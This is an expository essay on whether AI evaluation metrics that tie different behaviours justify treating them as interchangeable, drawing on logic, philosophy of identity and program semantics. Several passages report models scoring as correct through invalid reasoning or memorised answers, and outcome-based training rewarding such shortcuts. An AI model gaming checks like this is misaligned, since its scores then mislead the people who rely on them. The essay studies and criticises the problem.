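# Whether evaluation metrics that cannot distinguish behaviours may treat them as equivalent

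## What does it mean for a metric to treat two behaviours as the same?

An evaluation metric is any procedure that assigns a score or verdict to something an AI system does. Examples include benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), software test suites, and AI models that grade the work of other AI models. Developers use metrics to compare systems, choose which outputs training should reward, and decide whether a system is ready for release.

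Any usable metric discards most of the detail in a behaviour. A pass/fail grade on a thousand-word proof, for example, keeps only one bit. Very different behaviours can therefore get the same score, and people who see only the score often treat them as equivalent, by reporting them as equals or replacing the more expensive one with the cheaper one. The tie depends only on the metric, but whether it justifies treating the behaviours this way depends on what someone wants them for, which requires a separate argument.

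### Ties and classes

Mathematically, a metric is a function $M$ from a set of behaviours to a set of scores. The scores may be numbers, letter grades or just "pass" and "fail". The behaviours may be single outputs, policies (rules for producing outputs from inputs) or whole models. Much of the confusion about tied scores comes from switching between these meanings of "behaviour". Two behaviours $x$ and $y$ tie when $M(x) = M(y)$.

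Every behaviour ties with itself, since $M(x) = M(x)$, so tying is reflexive. If $x$ ties with $y$, then $y$ ties with $x$, so it is symmetric. If $x$ ties with $y$ and $y$ ties with $z$, then all three have the score $M(y)$, so $x$ ties with $z$ and tying is transitive. A relation with these three properties is an equivalence relation. It sorts behaviours into groups, where every behaviour belongs to exactly one group and two behaviours share a group exactly when they tie. The group that contains $x$ is its equivalence class, $[x]_M = \{y : M(y) = M(x)\}$. However many behaviours are scored, a pass/fail check has at most two classes, and whole-number marks from 0 to 10 give at most eleven.

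We can call this relation "metric equivalence", which always means equivalence according to $M$. The two scores must be exactly equal. Close scores are not enough to group behaviours into equivalence classes, because a chain of small differences can add up to a large one.

### Four answers to one problem

Suppose the problem is to write 16/64 in lowest terms, which is 1/4. A sound answer divides top and bottom by 16. A faulty answer strikes out the 6 in both numbers, which happens to leave 1/4. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this fraction to illustrate numerical coincidence, one of six kinds of error they found behind a small language model's right results. They counted 22 cases of it. A memorised answer is the result alone, reproduced from the model's training data. A wrong answer divides 16 by 16 but 64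 by 8, and gives 1/8.

One metric, a final-answer checker, compares the last line of each with 1/4 and ignores the rest. A second metric also checks the reasoning and returns separate verdicts on the result and the working.

| Answer | Final-answer checker | Checker that also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound: divides both numbers by 16, gives 1/4 | right | right, valid working |
| Faulty: strikes out the 6s, gives 1/4 | right | right, no valid working |
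| Memorised: gives 1/4 with no working | right | right, no valid working |
| Wrong: gives 1/8 | wrong | wrong, no valid working |

The final-answer checker produces two classes, one of which contains the sound, faulty and memorised answers together. The checker that reads the reasoning produces three, because it puts the sound answer in a class of its own. The second checker refines the first because it splits a class without joining any. In symbols, $F$ refines $C$ when $F(x) = F(y)$ always implies $C(x) = C(y)$. An equivalent test, often easier to apply, is whether you can work out the $C$ score from the $F$ score alone. Here you can, by ignoring the verdict on the reasoning, which merges the split classes again.

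A more demanding metric is not necessarily a finer one. Suppose the checker returns a single pass, and only for a right result with valid working. It separates the sound answer from the memorised 1/4, which the final-answer checker did not, but it puts the memorised 1/4 in the same class as 1/8, which the final-answer checker kept apart. Neither metric refines the other. The same is true of the two scoring rules that Mang and colleagues compare. Standard Pass@N counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts reaches the right result, while Verified Pass@N also requires sound reasoning, as judged by the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, a model they had trained on final answers alone scored 26.7% on the verified measure with 1,024 attempts per problem, and 31.2 points higher on the standard one. The difference comes from problems on which the model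 reached the right result at least once but never, in Gemini's judgement, by sound reasoning.

Refining a metric doesn't remove every tie either. The faulty and the memorised answer still share a class in the right-hand column. A further verdict on whether an answer shows any working could separate them. But a model that has memorised a textbook solution, working included, may write a text identical to the sound answer, and any metric that depends only on the text must then give both the same score. This is a practical worry. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 study of contaminated benchmarks, reports that when the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 40% of each question in MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, it still gave the right answer 41.2% of the time.

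 It can hardly have worked those problems out from less than half of their text.

### The same output, the same policy, the same model

Strict identity is a much stronger relation than a tie. If $x$ and $y$ are strictly identical, they are one thing, so whatever is true of $x$ is true of $y$. A tie guarantees only that they have the same score. Several kinds of sameness lie between these two, and each can hold at one level of behaviour but not at the next.

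Different policies can produce the same outputs on a benchmark. One policy for reducing fractions is to divide by the greatest common divisor, and another is to strike out any digit that appears both above and below the line. Their answers are equal in value on 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, which are the only two-digit fractions below 1 on which striking out digits works, apart from trivial cases like 10/20. A benchmark made of those four problems would give both policies full marks, but on 13/39 the first policy gives 1/3 and the second gives 1/9. Changing the question can expose memorisation in the same way. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a small edit that alters the meaning of a problem should change the answer of a model that reasons, while a model that relies on recall may go on giving the old one.

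A language model's policy is a probability distribution, since the same prompt can lead to different completions. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore count two models as equal on a task only if $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$, that is, if each completion $y$ to each prompt $x$ is equally probable under both. Comparisons that need less computation don't establish this equality. Auditors often use greedy decoding, which takes only the most likely next word at every step. As Gao and colleagues point out, this compares only the peaks of the distributions. Suppose one model writes "1/4" with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.55. Greedy decoding gives the same output for both, but a user who samples from them will soon notice the difference. A pass/fail check can also miss differences, because two models with equal pass rates can fail in entirely different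 ways.

Two models can also have identical policies and still differ internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture records its output for every possible input. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary gradient descent, and their hidden neurons build up the skull in radically different ways. When the researchers varied the connection weights, the evolved network was far better at producing meaningful variations on the picture. Either network will do for someone who only wants the skull, but someone who wants to modify the network afterwards has a reason to care which one they get.

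### What reward models, AI judges and averages score

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. In the most common design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a Bradley-Terry reward model, the difference between two rewards determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. If two responses get the same reward, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one, but this can happen when only one of them is true.

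An AI judge is a language model instructed to rate a response, typically from 1 to 5, or to compare two responses. Coarse scales make ties frequent, but a more basic difficulty is that a judge may give the same response different ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models rate each response ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. Even the steadiest judges gave their most frequent rating only 70–80% of the time. Such a judge is not a function from responses to ratings. A response may get a 3 now and a 4 later, so the relation "gets the same rating as" is not even reflexive. One repair is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge model assigns to each. This gives a fixed score for a fixed input, so the definitions above apply again.

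A benchmark average scores a whole model by the proportion of its outputs that are correct across the benchmark's items. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, says that people use this figure to measure both benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that they tie on the benchmark should specify which metric it means.

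Averages in particular can give equal scores to models that answer very differently. If two models each get seven questions out of ten right, they may have only four right answers in common, with just one of them right on each of the other six. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports two models with the same accuracy, 0.833, whose successes fall differently across easy and hard questions. A scoring method that accounts for difficulty separates them. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Pairs of models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. The prompts were fixed and the decoding was deterministic, so sampling noise does not explain the differences.

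Rankings, like averages, can hide differences. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), a majority of experts and a majority of crowd workers picked opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons between model responses, yet both groups' votes put the six models in the same order. The two sets of votes are equivalent for someone who wants only the order, but not for someone who uses the individual verdicts.

### Four ways of treating tied behaviours as equivalent

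Treating two behaviours as equivalent can mean reporting them as equal, swapping one for the other, training without favouring either, or exempting one from tests that the other has passed. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and each needs its own justification.

Reporting two behaviours as equal requires the least justification when the report claims only that they got the same result. If one answer reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by a sound method and another does it by cancelling the 6s, it is acceptable to report that both are right, but false to report that both show an ability to reduce fractions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score rather than of the test in isolation. A report of equality therefore needs evidence for anything it claims beyond the score.

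Swapping one system for another with the same score requires an argument that the tie guarantees the same result in the intended use. Yang and Wang simulate a drug study in which an AI annotator reads patients' records for adverse events. Two of their simulated annotators have nearly equal accuracy (93.6% and 93.8%), but the first mostly misses events among treated patients and the second among untreated ones. The true effect is 1.0, but the study estimates 0.37 with the first annotator, which makes the drug look safer than it is, and 1.43 with the second, which makes it look more dangerous. A third annotator, with 85% accuracy and random errors, yields 0.62, which is closer to the truth than either. Swaps can also happen without the user's knowledge. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers who answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. No single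 response reveals this, so an auditor has to examine a batch.

Training that does not favour one behaviour over another is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each answer gets an "advantage", $(r_i - \mu)/(\sigma + \epsilon)$, where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the four answers to 16/64 form one group, with a reward of 1 for right results and 0 for wrong ones. The mean is 0.75, the wrong answer gets about −1.73, and the sound, faulty and memorised answers get about +0.58 each. Training then encourages striking out the 6s exactly as much as dividing by 16. Without the wrong answer, every reward would be the same, so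 every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) names this situation in its title. Treating behaviours as equal in this way is harmless only if the developers would be content with any of the tied behaviours, in whatever mixture training leaves them.

Exemption assumes that two behaviours that tie on one metric would also get the same verdict from another. Suppose the sound answer has passed the check on its working, and someone exempts the memorised answer from that check because both gave 1/4. This inference is invalid because, by the definition of refinement, a tie on $M$ settles the verdict of a test $T$ in general only if $M$ refines $T$, and the final-answer checker does not refine the check on the working. People make a similar inference when they credit a hosted copy of a model with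 the original's benchmark results because the two share a name. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served a different distribution of outputs from the weights Meta had released.

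## When does sameness in one respect allow one thing to replace another?

Someone who credits a hosted copy of a model with the original's test results is taking a statement that is true of one thing and substituting another. Logicians since Leibniz have asked when this is valid, mostly using people, planets and numbers as examples. Most uses don't require the two things to be strictly identical, but equal scores are often not enough, so one has to find out what is sufficient for each use.

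### Leibniz on identity and substitution

Strict identity guarantees that whatever is true of $x$ is true of $y$. Philosophers call this guarantee the indiscernibility of identicals, or Leibniz's law, and write it as

$$x = y \rightarrow (\phi(x) \rightarrow \phi(y)),$$

where $\phi$ stands for any statement about a thing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) explains, the law and the axiom $x = x$ together yield the other formal properties of identity. To get symmetry, for example, let $\phi(v)$ be the statement "$v = x$". It holds of $x$, so if $x = y$ it also holds of $y$, which means that $y = x$. In practice people mostly use the law in reverse: if something is true of $x$ and false of $y$, then $x$ and $y$ are two things.

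Tying, like identity, is an equivalence relation, but it doesn't obey Leibniz's law. Neither does "is the same size as", or any other relation that can hold between things that differ in some way.

The converse of the law, the identity of indiscernibles, is that if everything true of $x$ is true of $y$, then $x$ and $y$ are one thing. Leibniz believed this, and in his fourth paper to Samuel Clarke (published online by The Newton Project) he tells of a gentleman who thought he could find two leaves perfectly alike in the garden of Herrenhausen. Princess Sophia challenged him to do it, and he ran all over the garden without finding any. Leibniz concluded that to suppose two things indiscernible is "to suppose the same thing under two Names".

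Whether he was right depends on what counts as a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* notes that the principle becomes trivial if the properties of $x$ include being identical with $x$, because nothing else could have that property. The interesting versions exclude such properties. Max Black (1952) challenged them by imagining a universe containing only two iron spheres, some distance apart, with the same diameter, colour and temperature. Each sphere has every quality the other has, including being some distance from a sphere like itself, yet there are two of them. A defender of the principle can insist that there is only one sphere, at a distance from itself, but few people find that more believable than there being two.

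The outcome of this debate matters little for evaluation, because both sides are arguing about things that are alike in every respect, or at least in every qualitative respect, while a metric records only one respect or a few. The gentleman at Herrenhausen could easily have found two leaves that were both seven centimetres long to the nearest centimetre.

Leibniz also had a test for whether two terms are the same, which is whether one can replace the other in any statement without changing its truth (*salva veritate*, "with truth unharmed"). His example was "triangle" and "trilateral", which are interchangeable in everything Euclid proved. A manuscript discussed in *About an Unpublished Manuscript of Leibniz* adds the example of a ducat, a coin to which the words "golden" and "round" both apply, though they express different notions. *Leibniz Did Not State Leibniz's Law* (Hogan, 2014) describes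 substitution of terms as one of three principles that later writers have treated as one under the name "Leibniz's law". The principles are worth separating because the substitution test concerns words, while the other two concern things.

### Where even identity is not enough

Quine's *From a Logical Point of View* (1953) gives an example in which two expressions for the same city can replace each other in one sentence but not in another. Philip believes that Tegucigalpa is in Nicaragua. Tegucigalpa is the capital of Honduras, but if we replace the name with that description, we get "Philip believes that the capital of Honduras is in Nicaragua", which is false. The same replacement doesn't change whether "Philip landed in Tegucigalpa" is true.

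Quine calls the position after "believes that" referentially opaque, because the truth of a belief report depends on how we refer to a thing as well as on which thing it is. Such cases do not refute Leibniz's law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* stresses, they refute only the claim that two names for one thing are interchangeable everywhere, which the law does not imply.

Something similar can happen in an evaluation. Suppose an AI judge sees a response along with the name of the system that wrote it. The same text may then get a 4 under one name and a 3 under another. These scores don't contradict each other, because the judge is scoring the name and text together. But a developer who wants to replace one text with another because they are word for word the same needs to make sure the judge doesn't see the names.

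### Quine's maxim

The best case for treating indistinguishable things as the same comes from another essay in Quine's book, "Identity, Ostension, and Hypostasis". It starts from the puzzle of whether you can bathe in the same river twice. Let $a$ be a momentary stage of the river Cayster, and $b$ another stage two days later. Let $c$ be the water of $a$ at that later date, half of it in the lower valley and half dispersed in the Aegean Sea. Then $a$ and $b$ belong to the same river, while $a$ and $c$ belong to the same water. Nothing in $a$ itself makes either grouping the right one. But if everything we want to say about a stage applies equally to all the other stages of its river, we can stop talking about stages and just talk about rivers.

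Quine then generalises. If, in some discussion, whatever we say of one person applies to everyone with the same income, we may as well make income groups our subject. His maxim is that things we can't distinguish in the terms of a given discourse "should be construed as identical for that discourse". He immediately gives a more careful version, in which the statements come to refer to new and fewer objects, and one new object replaces all the old ones that were indistinguishable from each other. So nobody has to believe that two clerks on the same salary are one clerk, because the statements are now about income groups.

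The fractions 16/64 and 1/4 are different pairs of whole numbers, but they count as the same rational number because $x/y \sim u/v$ exactly when $xv = yu$, and here both products are 64. Anyone adding or multiplying rational numbers can replace one with the other without changing the value of the result. Someone reducing fractions to lowest terms has to distinguish them, because the task is to turn 16/64 into 1/4.

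### The quotient construction

A theorem supports Quine's maxim. A structure for a language is a set of objects together with a record of which of the language's predicates hold of which objects. Two objects are indiscernible if exchanging one for the other never changes the truth of any formula in the language, whatever other objects the formula mentions. The quotient is a second structure, whose objects are the equivalence classes of indiscernible objects in the first. A predicate $F$ holds of the class $[x]$ exactly when it holds of $x$. The choice of member doesn't matter, because $F$ holds of either every member of a class or none.

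Every sentence of the language is true in the quotient exactly when it is true in the original. This holds by construction for the simplest statements, and "not" and "and" preserve it. "Something is $F$" also keeps its truth value, because if an object is $F$ then so is its class, and if a class is $F$ then so are its members.

Suppose Ann and Bob earn 30,000 each, Carla earns 50,000, and the language has just one predicate, "earns less than". The original structure has three people, and the quotient has two income groups. "Someone earns less than Carla" is true in both (with "Carla" now naming her group), and "everyone earns less than someone" is false in both. The quotient does not preserve the number of people. "At least two people earn less than Carla" is true of the people and false of the groups, but this language can't express it because it has no way to say that Ann and Bob are different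 people. Adding an identity sign with the usual axioms would not help, because in a language of this kind no set of sentences can force the sign to mean identity rather than indiscernibility.

A leaderboard is close to being a quotient, because it replaces models with their scores and keeps the order of those scores. A reader who only wants to know which scores are higher loses nothing by forgetting the models, and for that reader Quine's maxim is good advice.

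In a later book Quine conceded that indiscernibility in a language may not amount to genuine identity, but he held that any difference is "unobservable from within the language". Béziau (2003), in *Quine on Identity*, thinks this proves too little. In his example, country people in Brazil have one word for every sparkling drink, so by Quine's reasoning champagne would be as good as Coca-Cola for them. But when they drink the two, they may taste a difference that they can't put into words. Quine's theorem applies only to sentences of the language, so it doesn't show that the drinks are interchangeable for other uses.

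### Could the metric define what it measures?

A more radical defence of ties would deny that there is anything for the metric to miss. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, so the concept of length is the set of operations by which we measure length. This view is known as operationalism. Bridgman was impressed by Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either are or are not simultaneous, without asking how anyone would find out, and Bridgman wanted to prevent another surprise of that kind.

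Applied to a metric, the view would make "ability to reduce fractions" mean "score on this test of reducing fractions". Two models with the same score would then have the same ability by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether they really do.

But Bridgman concluded that different operations define different concepts, which limits what a tie can show. He held that length measured by laying rods end to end and length measured with beams of light are strictly two concepts and should have two names. In practice, he accepted a single name as long as measurements had revealed no numerical difference. In the same way, a final-answer checker and a checker that reads the working would define two abilities, and a tie on the first would establish sameness only in the first ability. Skipping the second check because of that tie would mean inferring sameness in the second ability too, and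 Bridgman refused to make that kind of inference without evidence.

The usual complaint against operationalism is that it cannot explain how one measurement can be better than another. Calling a new thermometer more accurate than an old one presupposes that both measure the same thing. If each defined its own concept of temperature, we couldn't use the new one to correct the old. An operationalist can answer that "better" means something like "agrees more closely with a wider range of other procedures". That may well be a workable account of accuracy, but it gives up the idea that any single procedure is the final authority.

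### Geach's surmen

Peter Geach raised a different objection to Quine's maxim. He called two men "the same surman" if they have the same surname, and imagined a fragment of English that cannot distinguish between men who share one. Under Quine's maxim, we should take the fragment to be about things that are strictly identical whenever they have the same surname, so exactly one of them has the surname Jones. Geach asks "which of the Jones boys is he?", because a surman is by definition a man and so ought to be one of the Joneses.

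He thought this absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on identity gives two replies, and both seem right. One is that the objects of the reinterpreted fragment are classes of men, and "is a man" changes its meaning along with everything else, so it now holds of classes. "Every surman is a man" is still true in the fragment, though no class has a brain. The other is that we could pick one man to represent each surname. Geach's question then has an answer, but the answer depends on whom we picked, and we can ask the question only in the fuller English we started with.

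So the maxim isn't incoherent. But an engineer who keeps one of several tied outputs is also just picking a representative. Which Jones we pick makes no difference within the fragment, but it may matter a great deal to the other Joneses if, for instance, someone uses the list to decide who gets to vote.

Geach also complained that the maxim commits us to too many things. A single book contains individual inscriptions, word types and dictionary entries, and someone who applied Quine's maxim to every fragment of English would have to believe in a separate domain for each. The same encyclopedia entry replies that a theory is committed only to what has to be in its own domain, so speakers of full English aren't committed to surmen just because somebody could speak a poorer language.

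### When a new predicate arrives

Geach was right, though, that things we can't distinguish in one theory may be easy to distinguish in a richer one. If we add the predicate "was born in Leeds" to the fragment, we can tell some of the Joneses apart. Likewise, if the final-answer checker also judged the working, it would separate right answers with sound working from right answers with faulty working.

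A vocabulary that keeps the old predicates and adds new ones refines the old vocabulary, so it still distinguishes everything the old one did. Likewise, if two behaviours get different noise-free scores, that difference still distinguishes them after new questions are added, but a new question may break a tie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relative identity has a good argument that sameness is not relative to a vocabulary. To describe what happens when we add predicates to a language, we have to start with two objects that the old predicates failed to separate. If Martians can distinguish $a$ from $b$ and we can't, then $a$ and $b$ already differed before we had a predicate that let us report the difference.

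### Goodman's forgery

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) discusses a case that bears on how much weight we should give to predicates that nobody has yet. Rembrandt's *Lucretia* hangs beside a perfect copy. X-rays or chemical tests can show which is the original, but you can't tell by looking. Is there any aesthetic difference between the two pictures for you now?

Goodman thought there is. You may learn to see a difference that you can't see today, and knowing that one picture is a copy is evidence that there may be a difference to learn. That knowledge also changes how you look at the pictures now, since looking becomes a kind of training. He pointed to Han van Meegeren, whose fake Vermeers convinced leading experts in the 1930s. A few decades later it was hard to believe anyone had been fooled. As long as the fakes counted as Vermeers, experts used them as part of the standard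 for judging the next one. Once people could compare the genuine pictures with known forgeries, they quickly learned what to look for.

The history strongly supports the view that whether someone can tell two things apart depends on the person, the time and the examples available to learn from. Our inability to distinguish them now therefore doesn't show that nobody ever will. The same applies when an AI judge gives two responses the same rating, at least if a later judge might learn from examples that this one never had.

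As a guide to what we may substitute, however, the argument rules out too much. Any two distinct things might one day look different to someone. If that possibility were a reason never to exchange them, we couldn't even exchange two leaves used as bookmarks or two copies of a poster hung over a damp patch. Goodman's viewer has a special reason to care about the possibility, because the point of having the picture is to look at it closely, while someone who hangs the poster wants to hide a stain. We need a way to connect the differences that a metric misses with the use that someone has in mind.

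### The substitution condition

Let $U$ be a function that assigns to each behaviour the result of using it, described in whatever detail the user cares about. Ties on a metric $M$ are safe for this use when replacing a behaviour with one that ties with it never changes the result:

$$M(x) = M(y) \;\text{ implies }\; U(x) = U(y), \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Call this the substitution condition. It holds exactly when $U$ depends on $x$ only through $M$, that is, when there is some rule $g$ such that $U(x) = g(M(x))$ for every $x$. The proof takes two lines, one for each direction:

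1. If $U(x) = g(M(x))$ for every $x$, and $M(x) = M(y)$, then $U(x) = g(M(x)) = g(M(y)) = U(y)$.
2. If ties on $M$ guarantee the same result, let $g(s)$ be the result for any behaviour with score $s$. All of them give the same result, so $g$ is well defined and $U(x) = g(M(x))$.

In refinement terms, $M$ has to refine $U$. The encyclopedia's entry on relative identity says nearly the same thing, that an equivalence preserves a property if the property "spreads" from one member of a class to all the others. For example, being a Dalmatian spreads through all the stages of a dog's life, but having a grey muzzle doesn't.

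Suppose a cook who needs 16/64 of a litre of milk takes one of the four answers to 16/64 and looks only at the number. Let $U$ be whether the cook pours the right amount. Every answer that the final-answer checker marks right leads to the right amount, and every answer that it marks wrong leads to a wrong amount, so the condition holds. The cook can use the sound answer, the one that strikes out the 6s or the memorised one. If $U$ is instead the amount of milk in the jug, the condition fails, because 1/8 and 1/5 would both be marked wrong but lead to different amounts. Ties among the right answers are still safe. Ties are quite often harmless at one score and dangerous at another, and people who look only at passes tend not to notice.

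A teacher wants a worked example that pupils will imitate on 13/39. Here $U$ is what the pupils write. After the sound answer they write 1/3, and after the faulty one they strike out the 3s and write 1/9. Both answers got the verdict "right", so $g(\text{right})$ would have to be both 1/3 and 1/9, and this one pair is enough to show that no such rule exists. If the teacher only wants to know whether an answer teaches a valid method, the checker that also reads the working is enough, because its second verdict shows this. It isn't enough for planning the next lesson, because it gives the same verdicts to someone who strikes out digits and someone who writes down a bare result, and they need different help.

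No metric that ties two different behaviours is safe for every use. If $M(x) = M(y)$ but $x$ and $y$ are distinct, the condition fails when the use is to answer "is this $x$?", because the answer differs for $x$ and $y$. The question of whether a metric's ties are safe therefore has no answer until a use is named, unless the metric never ties distinct things. Such a metric is safe for every use by Leibniz's law.

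The condition also shows what each of the earlier positions gets right. For Quine, the uses are the sentences of a language, and he merges only things that those sentences can't distinguish, so the condition holds by construction. For a strict operationalist, the only use is the measurement itself, so $U = M$ and $g$ changes nothing. Béziau's drinker and Goodman's viewer have uses that depend on something the existing vocabulary leaves out.

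"For all $x$ and $y$" covers all the behaviours that might actually occur, and widening that set can break a condition that held before. For example, striking out digits is a good policy for someone who will only ever meet the few fractions on which it works. If the use involves chance, as it does whenever a model samples its words, $U(x)$ should be the whole probability distribution over results, because two behaviours can give the same result once by luck.

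It is hard to know whether the condition holds. If we could observe $U(x)$ for every $x$, we would hardly need $M$. In the cook's case, we can be confident without testing every possible answer because we know that the cook takes only a number from the page. The most dependable argument for a substitution is that the use takes in only the score, or something the score determines. Where the use takes in the whole behaviour, as when pupils receive the whole worked example, someone has to show that the differences the score misses don't matter to the use.

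### Repeated operations

So far each behaviour goes into a use once. Often it goes into something that produces another behaviour, which goes into something else. A tie at the beginning then has to last until the end, and for this we need a congruence, an equivalence that the operations respect. If $f$ is an operation on behaviours, the relation "ties on $M$" is a congruence for $f$ when

$$M(x) = M(y) \;\text{ implies }\; M(f(x)) = M(f(y)).$$

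Given congruence, a tie between $x$ and $y$ carries over to $f(x)$ and $f(y)$, then to $f(f(x))$ and $f(f(y))$, and so on for any number of applications. If the substitution condition holds for the final use, the result will be the same whether we started with $x$ or $y$. Without congruence, the argument fails at the first step, even if the tie was safe for a single use.

The standard example is the relation between whole numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3, as 2 and 11 do. Adding 4 to each gives 6 and 15, which also share a remainder, as do 4 and 22, the results of doubling them. Addition and multiplication always preserve this relation. Numbers related in this way can still differ in other respects, since 2 is even and 11 is odd. Béziau remarks that calling a relation a congruence, meaning that it is compatible, raises the question "compatible with what?" This relation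 is not compatible with raising 2 to the power of each number, since $2^2 = 4$ leaves remainder 1 and $2^{11} = 2048$ leaves remainder 2.

Two policies for reducing fractions can likewise agree on a short problem and disagree on a longer one that contains it. Dividing by the greatest common divisor and striking out shared digits both reduce 16/64 to 1/4. If the problem is extended to 16/64 + 13/39, with each fraction reduced before the addition, dividing by the greatest common divisor gives 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12, while striking out shared digits gives 1/4 + 1/9 = 13/36.

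We can sometimes repair a relation that isn't a congruence by splitting its classes until the operation respects them. For powers of 2, it is enough to compare remainders after division by 6 instead of 3. For a positive whole number $n$, that remainder determines whether $n$ is even or odd, which determines the remainder of $2^n$. The finer relation also respects addition and multiplication, so a calculation can mix all three operations in any order. But it makes fewer numbers interchangeable. For example, we can no longer exchange 2 and 11, because their remainders are now 2 and 5.

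## Where is it provably safe to merge what cannot be told apart?

Computer scientists have proved that some equivalences meet the substitution condition for particular uses. The proofs cover program fragments, the states an agent can be in, reward functions and models of an environment. Each guarantee can fail when the equivalence is used for something else.

### Programs that no context can distinguish

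A programmer who replaces one piece of code with another wants the rest of the program to keep working as before. The standard definition of equivalence for this purpose is contextual equivalence. A context $C[\cdot]$ is a program with a hole in it, and $C[p]$ is the complete program we get by filling the hole with the fragment $p$. Two fragments $p$ and $q$ are contextually equivalent if $C[p]$ and $C[q]$ give the same observable result for every context $C$.

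The tutorial *An Introduction to Logical Relations* (2019) illustrates this with two versions of a stack, one that stores its items in an array and one that uses a list. If they are contextually equivalent, a programmer can pick the faster one without changing any program's result. In *Bialgebraic Reasoning on Higher-Order Program Equivalence* (2024), the only observable result is whether the program ever stops. In a language whose programs can run forever, this still detects any difference in returned values, because if some context returned 6 with $p$ and 9 with $q$, we could extend it to stop on 6 and loop on 9.

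Two program fragments are contextually equivalent if every program that could contain them gives the same result with either one, so one can replace the other without changing the result. Contextual equivalence is also a congruence, meaning that if $p$ and $q$ are equivalent, they remain equivalent when built into the same larger fragment $D$. This holds because any context $C$ around $D[p]$ is also a context $C[D[\cdot]]$ around $p$, so it gives the same result with $q$. No coarser relation would be safe for every program, because if two fragments are not contextually equivalent, some program gives different results with them.

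A test suite runs a fragment in only a finite number of contexts. Suppose a function should double its input, and the suite tries it on 0 and 2. Both $x + x$ and $x \times x$ pass, but a program that supplies 3 gets 6 from one and 9 from the other. A suite that checks only observable results always gives contextually equivalent fragments the same score, but it can also give the same score to fragments that aren't equivalent. Since nobody can run every context, researchers prove equivalence indirectly. In one method, logical relations, they define two functions as related if they turn related inputs into related outputs, then prove that related fragments are contextually equivalent.

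A proof of equivalence covers only the contexts that the language allows. Ghica, Muroya and Waugh Ambridge (2019), in *Local Reasoning for Robust Observational Equivalence*, call program equivalences "notoriously fragile" because a new language feature can break them. OCaml, for example, has a function called `stat` that reports memory use. Once programs can measure the size of the code they are running, almost all the basic equivalences fail, including the one between a function call and the function's body with the argument filled in. *On Equivalences, Metrics, and Polynomial Time (Long Version)* (2015) explains that the relation also becomes finer if contexts may use the fragment being compared more than once.

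Running time is usually not an observable result, which is why the programmer could choose the faster stack. Someone whose program must finish by a deadline needs a stronger guarantee. Ghica and colleagues offer one by comparing the number of steps as well as the results, so a replacement can come with a proof that it never takes longer.

*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) applies this idea to software agents that do scientific work. It proves that a developer can replace a backend, a component that does part of an agent's work, without changing the results of any program that uses it, provided the replacement preserves which claims are accepted. The observable results here are the statuses of scientific claims, such as "contested", under a fixed rule for handling conflicts between claims. Two fragments that are equivalent in every context under one such rule can differ under another, so even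 a proof about all contexts depends on what we observe.

### States that call for the same action

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The usual mathematical model of this process is a Markov decision process, which specifies the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. An optimal policy maximises the expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted. State abstraction makes the problem smaller by treating several states as one.

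Walsh, Li and Littman set out five rules for merging states in a 2006 paper and summarise them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Each rule in the table requires less than the one above it, so it merges at least as many states. "Value" means expected total reward, and Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience.

| What merged states must share | Is a policy planned on merged states optimal? | Does Q-learning work? |
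|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities for every action | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action under optimal play | Yes | Yes |
| An optimal action and its value | Yes | It may not converge, but the actions it rates highest are optimal |
| An optimal action | Not always | Not always |

The strictest rule is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. The next states can therefore be matched by group, and the same argument applies to every later step.

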